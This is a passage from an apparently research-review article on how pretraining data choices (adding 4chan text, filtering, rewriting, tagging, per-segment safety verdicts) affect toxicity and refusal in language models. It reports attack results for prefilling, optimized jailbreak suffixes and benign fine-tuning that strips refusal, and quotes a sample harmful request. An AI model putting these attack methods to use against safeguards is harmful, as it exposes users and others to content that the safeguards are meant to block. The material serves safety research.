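| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| 10% 4chan | Supervised fine-tuning | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, by 8 points on Toxigen and 15 on RealToxicityPrompts. With any of the corrections, even just the prompt, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same correction. The prompt did not increase the loss.

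The advantage depends heavily on the method. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model scored only 1.7 points better than the clean model on Toxigen and 2.2 points better on RealToxicityPrompts. After DPO, it scored 11.4 and 16.7 points better. DPO barely changed the clean model, which is surprising because the method can detoxify models well. The datasets were general ones for training assistants, so perhaps they contained too few examples about toxicity to affect a model that had only a weak concept of it.

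The DPO result is arguably more relevant to assistants than the steering results, because post-training commonly includes preference training. DPO also caused little degradation, with a loss of 2.73 for the 4chan model and 2.71 for the clean one.

### The cost of steering

Strong steering almost eliminated toxic output from the 4chan model on Toxigen but raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. The clean model's loss rose only from 2.60 to 2.88. Perplexity therefore rose by about 84% for the 4chan model and 32% for the clean one.

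The greater damage to the 4chan model looks like evidence against the theory, because removing toxicity should do less damage if 4chan text makes it less entangled with other features. But a strength of 12 probably moved the 4chan model further, since the method measures strength in standard deviations and a model trained on both clean and abusive text probably varies more along its toxicity direction.

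Comparing the models at a similar loss is fairer. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. It scored far better on Toxigen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly worse on *RealToxicityPrompts* (14.28 against 13.33). With weak steering, the 4chan model had a lower loss than the clean model with medium steering (2.65 against 2.72), a better Toxigen score (16.25 against 28.31) and about the same score on *RealToxicityPrompts*.

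The 4chan text clearly improved the trade-off on Toxigen. On RealToxicityPrompts, it helped a little with weak steering and not at all with stronger steering. The team had fitted its probes to Toxigen. If it also took the steering directions from those probes, the models had an advantage on Toxigen that they would not have on other kinds of abuse.

Weak steering of the 4chan model reduced toxicity more than MEDA and INST, two methods that label toxic text during pretraining. But on *RealToxicityPrompts*, the clean model with strong steering was less toxic, scoring 13.33 against the 4chan model's 20.09. This contradicts the team's conclusion that weak steering of the 4chan model reduced toxicity more than every baseline.

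Some of the apparent improvement under strong steering may also come from worse writing. A toxicity classifier usually gives garbled text a low score, and at a loss of 3.23 the model had probably become noticeably less fluent. Human raters could check whether the steered completions were still coherent.

The entanglement explanation is also untested in real models. The team measured entanglement only in the toy transformer, because nobody knows how many features a real language model has. In Olmo-1B, they measured how accurately probes could detect toxicity, which could improve even if the toxicity direction overlapped just as much with others.

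The strategy also carries a risk that filtering does not. Part of the team's motivation was earlier evidence that post-training leaves the mechanism behind toxic output in place and merely bypasses it. They reasoned that developers might as well strengthen the model's concept of toxicity so that the bypass works better. But if the bypass fails, users get a model that is more toxic than one trained on clean text. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the steering out. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO change the weights, but benign fine-tuning might undo those changes, which the experiment did not test.

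Training can also greatly reduce toxic output without extra toxic text. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. It made output up to ten times less toxic than no treatment did, and up to three times less toxic than methods such as DPO did. The two studies used different tests, so their results are hard to compare. Suppressing toxic tokens could also weaken a model's ability to identify toxicity, as filtering does.

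### Why about 10%?

With steering, toxicity on Toxigen fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then began to rise again but stayed below the clean model's level. DPO and supervised fine-tuning gave similar curves, with their lowest Toxigen scores at 15%. After DPO, the score was 38.9 with no 4chan text, 33.9 with 5%, 27.5 with 10%, 26.9 with 15% and 29.3 with 20%. Scores varied much less after supervised fine-tuning. On RealToxicityPrompts, DPO and supervised fine-tuning both did best at 10%, but by less than a point over 15%.

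Two opposing effects could produce this shape. The first 4chan posts teach the model a concept it had barely learned from C4, which makes correction much more effective. Later posts add less to the concept but keep making the model more likely to write abuse, so there is more to correct. The detection results fit this account, because the models were still getting better at recognizing toxicity at 25%, even though they became harder to keep from producing it beyond 10%. The team did not test this explanation and regards the mechanism as an open question.

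The 10% figure is also imprecise. The experiment tested mixtures in steps of 5%, with two training runs per mixture, so the true optimum for these models could easily be 8% or 14%. The team advises developers to find their own figure by experiment.

### Adversarial prompts

The team also tested whether 4chan text made models more resistant to jailbreaks. They attacked each model with 200 adversarial prompts based on harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the model trained with 10% 4chan text. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%.

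Steering itself plainly helped. The further difference between the two steered models is much less certain. It amounts to 92 successes out of 200 against 77 out of 200. If the two models were equally vulnerable, the best estimate of their shared success rate would be 169/400, or 42.25%. The standard error of the difference would then be

√(0.4225 × 0.5775 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.049.

The observed difference is 0.075, so *z* is 0.075/0.049, or about 1.5. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. If the true difference is 7.5 points, researchers would need roughly 680 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If both models were given the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt might be more sensitive, but that requires the individual results.

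The strongly steered 4chan model had a loss of 3.23, so some attacks may have failed because it could no longer write usable instructions. These pretrained models had no refusal training, so a failed attack does not mean the model refused.

A later experiment also shows no sign of a large effect. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* describes 1.7-billion-parameter models that were trained on rewritten harmful text starting at different points in pretraining, or not at all. With ordinary text generation, the same kind of attack worked about equally well on all of them.

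### Is 4chan text like the text that filters remove?

The experiment added 4chan posts to the training data. Its results apply directly to a developer's decision about whether to filter only if those posts resemble what the filter would remove.

The posts come from a dataset that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) compiled for *Raiders of the Lost Kek*. It contains 134.5 million posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board between 2016 and 2019, many of them racist or misogynistic. Perspective scored only 37% of the posts above 0.5 for toxicity, although the Harvard team describes 4chan as almost completely toxic. Much of the rest is ordinary argument about elections and world events, written in the board's own slang.

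The filter that produced C4 removed very different material. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) took 100,000 of the documents that the filter's word list had excluded and grouped them by topic. Only 31% of these documents were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, health, law and politics. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-Aligned English.

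Restoring a clinic's page on sexual health to the training data would probably teach a model some medicine and very little about abuse. A news report that quotes a racist speech might teach it more than a 4chan post would, because the report shows both the abuse and how other people respond to it. The 4chan experiment doesn't show which of these documents matter, but it suggests that filtering out only obvious abuse could still make a model harder to correct, since much of what the team added was obvious abuse.

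The experiment also lacks a control for the type of writing, since 4chan data adds informal conversation as well as toxicity. A control like the one in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* would be a model trained on C4 plus 10% harmless forum posts. If that model were also easier to steer, toxicity would not be the cause.

Dodge and colleagues released a version of C4 without the word-list filter. It has 198 billion tokens, compared with 156 billion in the filtered version. Researchers could test filtering more directly by pretraining one model on each version, applying the same steering or DPO to both, and seeing which ends up less toxic.

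### Share of the corpus or number of examples?

The Harvard models were trained on about 20 billion tokens of clean text, while Reflection AI's Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Whether a result from the small corpus applies to the large one depends on what makes a concept easy to steer, which could be its share of the corpus or the number of times it appears.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, provide evidence that the number matters. They studied factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they fitted a linear formula to the model's internal processing and used it to edit the activations. A successful edit would make the model answer that Miles Davis played guitar instead of trumpet.

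The edits succeeded more often when the two terms in a fact had appeared together more often in pretraining (r = 0.82). They became almost fully reliable once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The point in pretraining at which a model reached that number did not matter. These results are correlational and concern facts, not a style such as toxicity.

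If toxicity has a similar threshold, a large corpus may exceed it even after strict filtering. The 10% mixture contained roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan text. In a corpus the size of Beam's, a filter that let through one toxic token in 10,000 would leave about 2.4 billion toxic tokens. Adding more toxic text might then make the model more toxic without making it easier to correct.

The toy experiments suggest the opposite. In the work by Elhage and colleagues and in the Harvard team's small transformer, features competed for limited space, and the outcome depended on how common each feature was relative to the others. By that reasoning, toxicity could remain badly entangled in a model trained on trillions of tokens if nearly all of them were clean. Researchers could help resolve this by pretraining models on corpora of different sizes, keeping the amount of toxic text fixed in one set and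 its share fixed in another.

Merullo and colleagues also found that a model can recall a fact correctly even when its internal representation of that fact is hard to edit. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but edits to that relation worked only 44% of the time. The star and constellation pairs had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. Similarly, a model trained on filtered text might identify most toxic comments but respond poorly to steering. Detection tests like those of Longpre and colleagues would then underestimate the drawbacks of filtering.

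Later work offers only partial support for the idea that harmful text improves internal representations. *Alignment Pretraining* cites the Harvard result as consistent with its own findings, but its experiments concerned text about how AI systems behave, not abuse. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* is a closer comparison. Its 1.7-billion-parameter models were trained on 600 billion tokens, about 30 times as many as the Harvard models. The earlier these models started training on rewritten harmful text, the better linear probes could separate safe from unsafe web pages, but the improvement was slight unless the harmful text also carried warning labels.

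## Refusal after training on safe text only

Two studies tested what happens when a developer filters a model's pretraining data and then trains the model to refuse, a question the detection and steering experiments leave open. In the first, a model pretrained on very safe text complied with more harmful requests than a model pretrained on ordinary text, but the researchers measured this only after further training on school mathematics. The second study used an invented world of drugs and symptoms. Both of its filtered models learned to refuse, but the less strictly filtered one could still answer many harmful questions correctly once an attack got past the refusal.

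### The score-0 experiment

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. They scored text for harm from 0 to 5, then trained one model on the full mixture and another only on text that scored 0.

Even mild content can keep a text from scoring 0. Under the team's scoring instructions, the word "damn" or a passing reference to alcohol scores 1. Sarcasm, a brief mention of politics, or medical advice without a disclaimer scores 2, and a brief mention of weapons, self-harm or crime scores 3. Scores of 4 and 5 cover slurs, encouragement of violence and instructions for illegal acts. Two classifiers scored each text and the team used the higher score, so a text counted as safe only if both gave it 0. A history of the First World War would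 almost certainly fail, as would most crime fiction. This filter removed much of the discussion of whole subjects, while the toxicity filters in earlier experiments mainly removed abusive wording.

The team then gave both models the same post-training on ordinary conversations mixed with two public collections of safety examples, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. About 10% of the data trained the models to refuse. The team next fine-tuned both models on benign data, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Finally, it gave the models harmful requests from four public benchmarks and used a classifier to judge whether each answer complied.

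The attack success rate was 38.8% for the model trained on the full mixture and 43.8% for the score-0 model. Maini and colleagues conclude that filtering alone increases risk because a model never trained on unsafe patterns "fails to learn how to respond to them".

### Learning to refuse and continuing to refuse

Both rates describe the models after the mathematics training. The team also tested its two main models straight after pretraining and straight after refusal training. One was the ordinary model, and the other was a "safety-pretrained" model whose pretraining data included rewritten harmful text, refusal dialogues and warning tags. After pretraining, the ordinary model completed harmful prompts 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained model 11%. After refusal training, both had attack success rates near zero. The mathematics training then raised the ordinary model's rate to 38.8%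 and the safety-pretrained model's rate only slightly.

The ordinary model's starting rate may have been a little higher than "near zero". Maini and colleagues also write that the rate nearly quadrupled during the mathematics training, to 38.8%, which means it started at about 10%.

Maini and colleagues do not include the score-0 model in that three-stage comparison and report its attack success rate only after the mathematics training, so the five-point difference has two possible explanations. The score-0 model may never have learned to refuse as well as the other model, as the team's explanation implies, or it may have learned equally well but lost more of that ability during the mathematics training. Testing both models just before the mathematics training would show which happened.

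If the score-0 model refused as reliably as the ordinary one after refusal training, a company would have little reason to worry unless it fine-tuned the model again, let customers fine-tune it, or released the weights.

Training on school mathematics can be enough to weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, cite evidence that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that has learned to open with an apology may stop doing so after training on thousands of examples in which every answer goes straight to the solution, while keeping whatever it learned in pretraining about how to carry out harmful requests.

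Li and colleagues also found a remedy that needs little data. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on educational web text, gave it ordinary refusal training and then fine-tuned it on GSM8K. Its attack success rate on direct harmful requests rose from near zero to 17.2%. When they mixed a very small number of the original post-training examples (30, for instance) into the mathematics data, the rate was 0.5%. They did not test this on a model like the score-0 one, but the result suggests that a developer who controls the fine-tuning could prevent most of the damage that Maini and colleagues measured. The remedy helped much less when the fine-tuning data was deliberately harmful. In that case, the rate was 71% with the extra examples and 84% without them.

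A model that withstands mathematics training may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Li and colleagues tested SafeLM, the safety-pretrained model released by Maini and colleagues, with prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. When given the first 20 characters of a harmful answer, SafeLM produced harmful content for 60.9% of requests, compared with 64.2% for the model pretrained on ordinary educational text, a difference of 11 out of 330 requests. The comparison is rough because the two models also had different post-training. Still, it gives no sign that SafeLM's resistance to benign fine-tuning extends to prefilling.

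Harmless fine-tuning can also erode the benefit of filtering in image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the same text-to-image model on datasets containing 0% to 9.6% unsafe images, then gave each version 10,000 prompts, most of them adversarial. The model trained without unsafe images produced unsafe ones 16.6% of the time, compared with 26.4% for the model trained on the largest share. Fine-tuning on a small set of attractive, safe pictures raised the first model's rate to 25.3% and narrowed the gap from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. Unlike the score-0 language model, the filtered image model was still the safer of the two after fine-tuning. However, these image models had not been trained to refuse, and Friedrich and colleagues suggest that their unsafe output rose because fine-tuning made them better at producing realistic images.

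### Lack of exposure, narrow data or chance

The score-0 model had seen some unsafe text before the test, because its post-training included harmful requests. So Maini and colleagues' explanation has to be that unsafe examples in post-training can't fully make up for their absence from pretraining.

The next step of their experiment gives this some support. They added back the text scored 1 to 3, rewritten in an educational style with explanations of the harm. Attack success fell to 33.6%, ten points below the score-0 model and five below the model trained on the original text.

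But the rewritten text restored whole subjects as well as exposure to harm, since much writing about politics, medicine, war and crime scores above 0 even when it is harmless. The score-0 model may have been trained on too little text about these subjects, and so formed poor representations of what harmful requests tend to be about. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add harmless passages on the same subjects, such as a guide to court procedure or advice on storing medicines, while still leaving out accounts of people doing harm. If attack success fell as far as it did with the rewritten text, exposure to harm would not be necessary for that reduction.

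Another useful comparison would be a model trained on the original text with scores from 0 to 3. This filter is closer to what a developer might use, because it removes slurs and criminal instructions but keeps newspapers and history books. We can infer very little about such a filter from the score-0 result.

A general loss of ability does not explain the difference, since the score-0 model averaged 42.7% accuracy over nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and the ordinary model averaged 42.8%. Heavy repetition of a small corpus also seems an unlikely explanation, because Maini and colleagues note that most web text in their corpus scores 0. However, their combined classifiers also flagged a good deal of harmless text, so the score-0 corpus was smaller than it would have been with a perfect filter.

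Chance is harder to rule out, partly because results vary with the choice of prompts. At attack success rates of around 41%, a difference of five percentage points is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if each model is tested on at least about 750 prompts.

Results also vary from one training run to another. Maini and colleagues give a single rate for each version of the data and don't measure this variation. Li and colleagues report spreads of 0.9 to 3.0 points in the attack success rates of their 1.7-billion-parameter models after benign fine-tuning, which gives some idea of its size. If these are standard deviations across repeated runs, and a typical value is 2 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. A difference of 5 points or more would then arise by chance about 8% of the time, and repeating the pretraining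 would presumably add more variation.

The result is suggestive, but it is stronger evidence that filtering did not help than that it hurt. Even the lack of improvement is surprising if a model that knows less about harm has less to refuse. But the test was not designed to detect ignorance. The classifier is instructed to judge whether an answer is a clear example of the harmful behaviour, not whether its advice would work, so confident nonsense about breaking into a bank's computers could count as a success. Other harmful requests, such as one for a threatening letter, need no special knowledge.

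Absolute rates from different laboratories are also hard to compare. Maini and colleagues reported that their ordinary base model completed 44% of harmful prompts. Li and colleagues reported 9.9% for a base model with the same architecture, using the prompts that Maini and colleagues released. Their model had trained on a different mixture of text, and the scoring may have differed too.

### A world where every fact is known

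Nobody can sort real web text perfectly into safe and unsafe, so a model trained on "safe" text may have learned from harmful pages that the filter missed. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a world, MedSafetyWorld, and training small models only on text about it. MedSafetyWorld contains 10,000 compounds with made-up names such as "glynervoxil" and 1,500 outcomes such as "acute appetite loss". A program sets which compounds, alone or in pairs, lead to which outcomes, labels each outcome safe or unsafe, and uses templates to turn these facts into millions of sentences.

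A sentence can run forward, from a compound to its outcome, or in reverse, from an outcome to a compound that causes it. Only reverse sentences about unsafe outcomes count as harmful, because a patient asks what a drug does, while a poisoner starts with the desired injury and asks for a drug that causes it. This is a simplification, since a doctor looking for the cause of a patient's heart failure asks the same question as the poisoner.

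The team compared five kinds of pretraining data. The table shows how four of them treat each category of sentence.

| Category | Example | Unfiltered | Filtered | Strictly filtered | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, safe | Drug A leads to lower blood pressure | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Forward, unsafe | Drug B leads to heart failure | Kept | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| Reverse, safe | Lower blood pressure can result from drug A | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
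| Reverse, unsafe | Heart failure can result from drug B | Kept | Removed | Removed | Rewritten as a danger |

The fifth version uses the same sentences as the filtered one and inserts short judgements of whether the preceding text is safe.

Each model had 135 million parameters and trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. Post-training taught it to answer harmless questions and to refuse when a user asked which compound causes an unsafe outcome. The team then attacked the models with prefilling, using either the word "the" or a label marking the answer as safe, and separately with benign fine-tuning. An attack succeeded only if the model named a correct compound. A compound chosen at random would cause a given outcome by itself only about once in 750 tries, so a high success rate means the model has learned which compounds cause which outcomes.

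### Refusal without exposure

Before any attack, all five models refused direct harmful requests, including the strictly filtered model, which had seen no sentence about an unsafe outcome in pretraining. At least in this world, a model can learn to refuse questions about things absent from its pretraining data.

The model trained only on safe text may have learned to refuse in a way that would work less well for a real assistant. The refusal examples named unsafe outcomes, so the model could learn which names to refuse. It could also learn to refuse names it had not seen in pretraining, much as Rathi and Radford suggest for models whose developers have filtered out a subject. A real assistant faces many kinds of harmful requests and needs some general idea of harm to recognize new ones. None of the models in MedSafetyWorld could form that idea in pretraining, because they had no novels, news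 or laws to learn it from. The experiment therefore can't show whether filtering real text would damage a model's general idea of harm.

### Harmful answers from harmless facts

The filtered model's refusal was easy to break. Prefilling succeeded 30.6% of the time, and after benign fine-tuning the attack success rate was 43.2%.

The model had never seen a sentence that started from an unsafe outcome and named its cause. But it had learned from forward sentences that drug B leads to heart failure, and from safe reverse sentences how to get from an outcome to a compound, so it could answer the poisoner's question. Real drug leaflets pose a similar problem for a filter, because their lists of side effects contain much of what a poisoner wants to know, arranged by drug instead of by injury.

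The fine-tuning result depends on what the harmless data contained, which Li and colleagues describe in two ways. In one description, the models practise safe reverse questions. These have the same form as the harmful ones, so answering thousands of them could easily teach a model to stop refusing. In the other, the models practise forward questions about pairs of compounds, which would make the loss of refusal more surprising.

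These figures show that filtering was not enough to make refusal robust. Telling whether it helped or hurt requires the unfiltered model's rates under the same attacks, which Li and colleagues present only in a chart. They argue that safe data is insufficient, not that it makes refusal worse, so MedSafetyWorld should not be cited as a second case of the score-0 result.

Rewriting harmful sentences to describe the outcome as a danger did worse than filtering here. Prefilling succeeded 43.0% of the time, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 62.0%. In the experiment by Maini and colleagues, however, adding rewritten text made the model safer than filtering alone. Different grading methods may explain much of this discrepancy. In MedSafetyWorld, an attack succeeds when the model states the fact correctly, and a sentence warning that drug B causes heart failure still teaches the model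 that fact. The classifier in the earlier study mainly recorded whether the model went along with a request, which training on warnings might well discourage. Rewriting could plausibly teach a model more harmful facts while also making it less willing to help.

The version with safety judgements had the best balance, with 7.6% for prefilling, 2.2% after fine-tuning and 75.0% accuracy on harmless questions. The 2.2% depended on mixing some of the original post-training examples into the fine-tuning data. With the same mixing, a model that had seen such judgements only in post-training scored 33.0%, so seeing them in pretraining also contributed.

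Strict filtering brought both attack rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. An attack counts only when the answer is correct, so a model that agreed to every harmful request but named the wrong compounds would also score near zero. The low attack rates therefore probably reflect a lack of knowledge more than stronger refusal.

The fall in accuracy seems to come from the same lack of knowledge. The harmless questions included forward questions about unsafe outcomes, such as what drug B does to a patient, and strict filtering had removed the sentences that answer them. If these made up a third of the test, a model that failed all of them and did as well as before on the rest would score about 49%. The actual score was slightly higher, so the model may have lost little besides its knowledge of side effects. That is still a serious loss for a medical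 assistant, because it could not usefully warn a patient who asked whether two drugs were dangerous together.

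## Keeping harmful text but rewriting or labelling it

Filtering leaves a model with few examples of harm. Several teams have instead kept the harmful text and changed how they present it to the model. Some label each harmful passage, while others rewrite it as a warning or a lesson. They want a model that recognizes harmful text without imitating it, but most of their experiments measured imitation or refusal much more carefully than recognition.

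### Marking sentences as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested conditional training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. A classifier scored every sentence in the pretraining data for toxicity, and the team put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each one, so the model learned how each kind of sentence reads. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" marker.

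The models were small, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training text. The average toxicity score of their output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training. The same classifier labelled the data and graded the output, so its biases may account for some of the drop.

To test plain filtering, the team removed the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest until the model had trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering came first or second at reducing unwanted output on all three tasks, which were avoiding toxic text, personal information and badly formatted code. On toxicity, conditional training did better than filtering and also did less damage to the model's general ability. Neither method made the models secure against an automated attacker, which was still finding prompts that produced more toxic replies at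 the end of a ten-round search.

Korbak and colleagues wanted models to learn from undesirable text without imitating it, but their main experiments did not test whether the models could identify toxic text. The "good" marker reduced toxicity so much that the model had almost certainly learned some difference between toxic and non-toxic sentences. This does not show whether the model could use that knowledge to classify a comment.

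### Labels in plain words

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tested models' ability to recognize toxic text. They cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens, scored each for toxicity with Perspective, and labelled many of them in one of two ways. MEDA adds a number, such as "toxicity: 0.5" for a toxic sample or "toxicity: 0.1" for a clearly harmless one. INST adds a phrase, such as "This is a non-toxic post." They left some toxic and some harmless samples unlabelled so that the models would also learn from ordinary text.

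For comparison, they trained models on a filtered corpus, replacing the 4.14% of samples that scored 0.5 or more with non-toxic ones, which kept the amount of text constant. The table shows the average change from ordinary pretraining across four models with 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 completions of a prompt is toxic.

| Method | Toxicity probability, plain prompt | Toxicity probability, non-toxic label in prompt | Bias detection |
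|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering with replacement | −17% | – | +2.5% |
| MEDA | −11% | −54% | +1.4% |
| INST | −8% | −61% | +1.3% |

Labelling worked better than filtering only when the prompt also contained the non-toxic label. With a plain prompt, models trained on labelled text wrote more toxic text than those trained on filtered data. The method therefore depends on whoever controls the prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that a user could deliberately get toxic text by adding the toxic label instead.

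The results do not support the team's expectation that filtering would especially harm detection. Given 32 worked examples, models judged whether a text was offensive, deliberately insulting or lewd, and whether it targeted a group. Filtered models did slightly better on average than labelled ones, but none of these models did well. With ordinary pretraining, the average AUC was between 50.0 and 53.8, where guessing would score 50.

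In a separate experiment, the team removed 2.5% of documents without replacing them, and detection fell by 8%. This drop may not show that filtering harms recognition. If the unfiltered model in that experiment also scored about 50, the filtered one scored about 46, which is worse than guessing and probably reflects noise.

The comparison is more useful for a larger model, with 8.3 billion parameters, which scored 54.7 with ordinary pretraining, 61.0 with filtering and 61.7 with INST. Filtering helped almost as much as labelling. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering hurt performance, but their largest losses came from removing 39% of a corpus, and mild filtering caused only small losses.

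### Rewriting, refusals and moral lessons

Maini and colleagues rewrote the harmful text. They started from the score-0 model, whose attack success rate was 43.8% after mathematics training, and added one component at a time.

| Added to the score-0 text | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| Moral-education articles as well | 20.0% |
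| Harmfulness tags as well | About 8% |

A language model with 8 billion parameters rewrote passages scored 1 to 3 for harm as podcasts, textbook chapters, talks and conversations for middle-school children. It was told to keep all the main ideas, explain why sensitive ones were sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own.

In one example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent tells a child that lynching was hurtful and often connected to racism. The new version is gentler but less informative. The opening that Maini and colleagues print doesn't mention Duluth or 1920, and it leaves out the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs.

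The team turned passages scored 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues, in which a user asks for something harmful based on the passage and an assistant declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. They often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations for variety. They then rewrote the dialogues as moral-education articles in the style of an educational website.

In Maini and colleagues' figures, rewriting lowered attack success by 10.2 percentage points, refusal dialogues by 8.5 and moral education by 5.1. Moral education also gave the smallest proportional reduction, although they write that it brought the largest gain. They always added the three in the same order, so moral education might have achieved more if it had come first.

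The sequence also does not show why the rate fell. Refusal dialogues directly teach a model to refuse, so they might have worked just as well without any rewritten text. If so, the score-0 model may have lacked practice at refusing more than it lacked knowledge of harm. Adding only the refusal dialogues to the score-0 text would help separate these explanations.

### How the tag guides decoding

Finally, the team inserted a special token, called a harmfulness tag, at random positions in unsafe passages only. They tried tagging 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and 5% worked best. A model trained on this text learns to assign the tag a higher probability when a passage is harmful, so that probability can be used as a built-in harm detector.

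Safe Beam Search uses this detector as the model writes. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers at once, extends each by a token, and retains the likeliest results. The safe version adds a check:

1. For each extended answer, it calculates the probability that the next token would be the harmfulness tag.
2. It discards the half of the answers with the highest probabilities.
3. From the rest, it keeps those that the model considers likeliest as text.

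Suppose a user asks which garden plant would kill a neighbour's dog, and the search has four possible openings for the reply. The tag's probability is 30% after "The best plant is", 20% after "You could use", 2% after "I can't help" and 1% after "If a dog has eaten". The search discards the first two, even if they are the most likely text.

The search only compares candidates with each other, so it keeps the least suspicious ones even when all of them are harmful. It also discards half the candidates when all are harmless, perhaps including the best answer. It protects only users whose provider runs it.

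The final figure of about 8% probably relies on this search, because Li and colleagues describe the tags as much less effective without it. Maini and colleagues also tried adding tags only in post-training, after ordinary pretraining, and attack success was about 30%. They conclude that tags work much better in pretraining. However, the 8% model seems to have also been trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, which had already lowered attack success to 20.0% without tags. A fairer test would give both models the same rewritten data and vary only when the tags appear.

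### When to introduce the harmful material

In January 2026, five members of the same team published a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They compared four models that differed in when rewritten text and refusals entered their pretraining data. One model had them from the beginning. Two others started with only safe text, one for the first 20% of pretraining and the other for the first 60%. The last trained on only safe text throughout. They ran the experiment with and without harmfulness tags.

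The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers.

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After refusal training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | 20% | 0% |
| Under optimized jailbreaks | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Immediately after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four under ordinary sampling. This fits the score-0 result, but it doesn't show that filtering is worse than doing nothing, because none of the four models was trained on the original harmful text.

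The team suggests that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language and the world, but that Safe Beam Search benefits from tags throughout training because it relies on the model predicting the tag accurately. Both explanations are hypotheses. A model that started later also trained on less of the rewritten material, and the team's five rounds of sampling do not show how much the results would vary between pretraining runs.

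Starting early did not reduce general ability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% when the interventions began immediately, 36.7% when they began at the 20% mark, 35.6% at the 60% mark, and 36.1% with safe text only. The biggest difference was on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the scores in the same order were 12.7%, 10.0%, 5.8% and 6.0%. The rewritten text may have restored facts that safe-only training left out. But in the earlier experiment by Maini and colleagues, adding rewritten text to the score-0 corpus slightly lowered the TriviaQA score, from 34.6% to 33.0%.

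### A verdict after every segment

Safety Reflection Pretraining, which Li and colleagues introduced in June 2026, puts a judgement directly after the text it describes, whereas random tags indicate only that harmful text is somewhere nearby. Li and colleagues split each document into segments of up to about 100 words, use a small classifier to judge each segment, and insert the verdict after it. The verdict is "Safe" or "Unsafe", and unsafe verdicts include a category such as violence. They also add an end-of-text marker after each unsafe verdict, which teaches the model to stop there.

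Post-training uses the same format. The model first writes a verdict on the user's request, then another after each segment of its answer. In one test, the researchers asked for instructions on breaking into a car and supplied the start of a compliant answer. The model continued for part of a sentence, labelled what it had written as unsafe and stopped.

Li and colleagues measured recognition directly by comparing a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had verdicts in both pretraining and post-training with one that had them only in post-training. The first flagged 91.2% of unsafe responses and the second 80.4%, so adding verdicts to pretraining cut the share of unsafe responses missed by more than half. Precision fell slightly, from 97.8% to 94.9%.

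The classifier that supplied the verdicts caught 91.3% of unsafe responses on the same benchmarks, almost exactly the same share as the model. The model may have learned to reproduce the classifier's judgements, including its mistakes. A company that runs its own model could catch a similar share of unsafe responses by applying the classifier to the finished answers.

The comparison also provides little evidence about whether filtering harms recognition, because it tested only the effect of adding labels. Both models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that its makers had already filtered for quality and safety. If anything, the result suggests that a filtered corpus still contains enough material to teach good recognition once someone labels it.

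Models that recognized harm better also resisted attacks better. The table shows how often models gave unsafe answers under prefilling and under optimized jailbreaks, which add a computer-generated string to the request. The jailbreak tests used two sets of requests, DirectHarm4 and AdvBench.

| Where the verdicts appeared | Prefilling | Jailbreak, DirectHarm4 | Jailbreak, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
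| Nowhere | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
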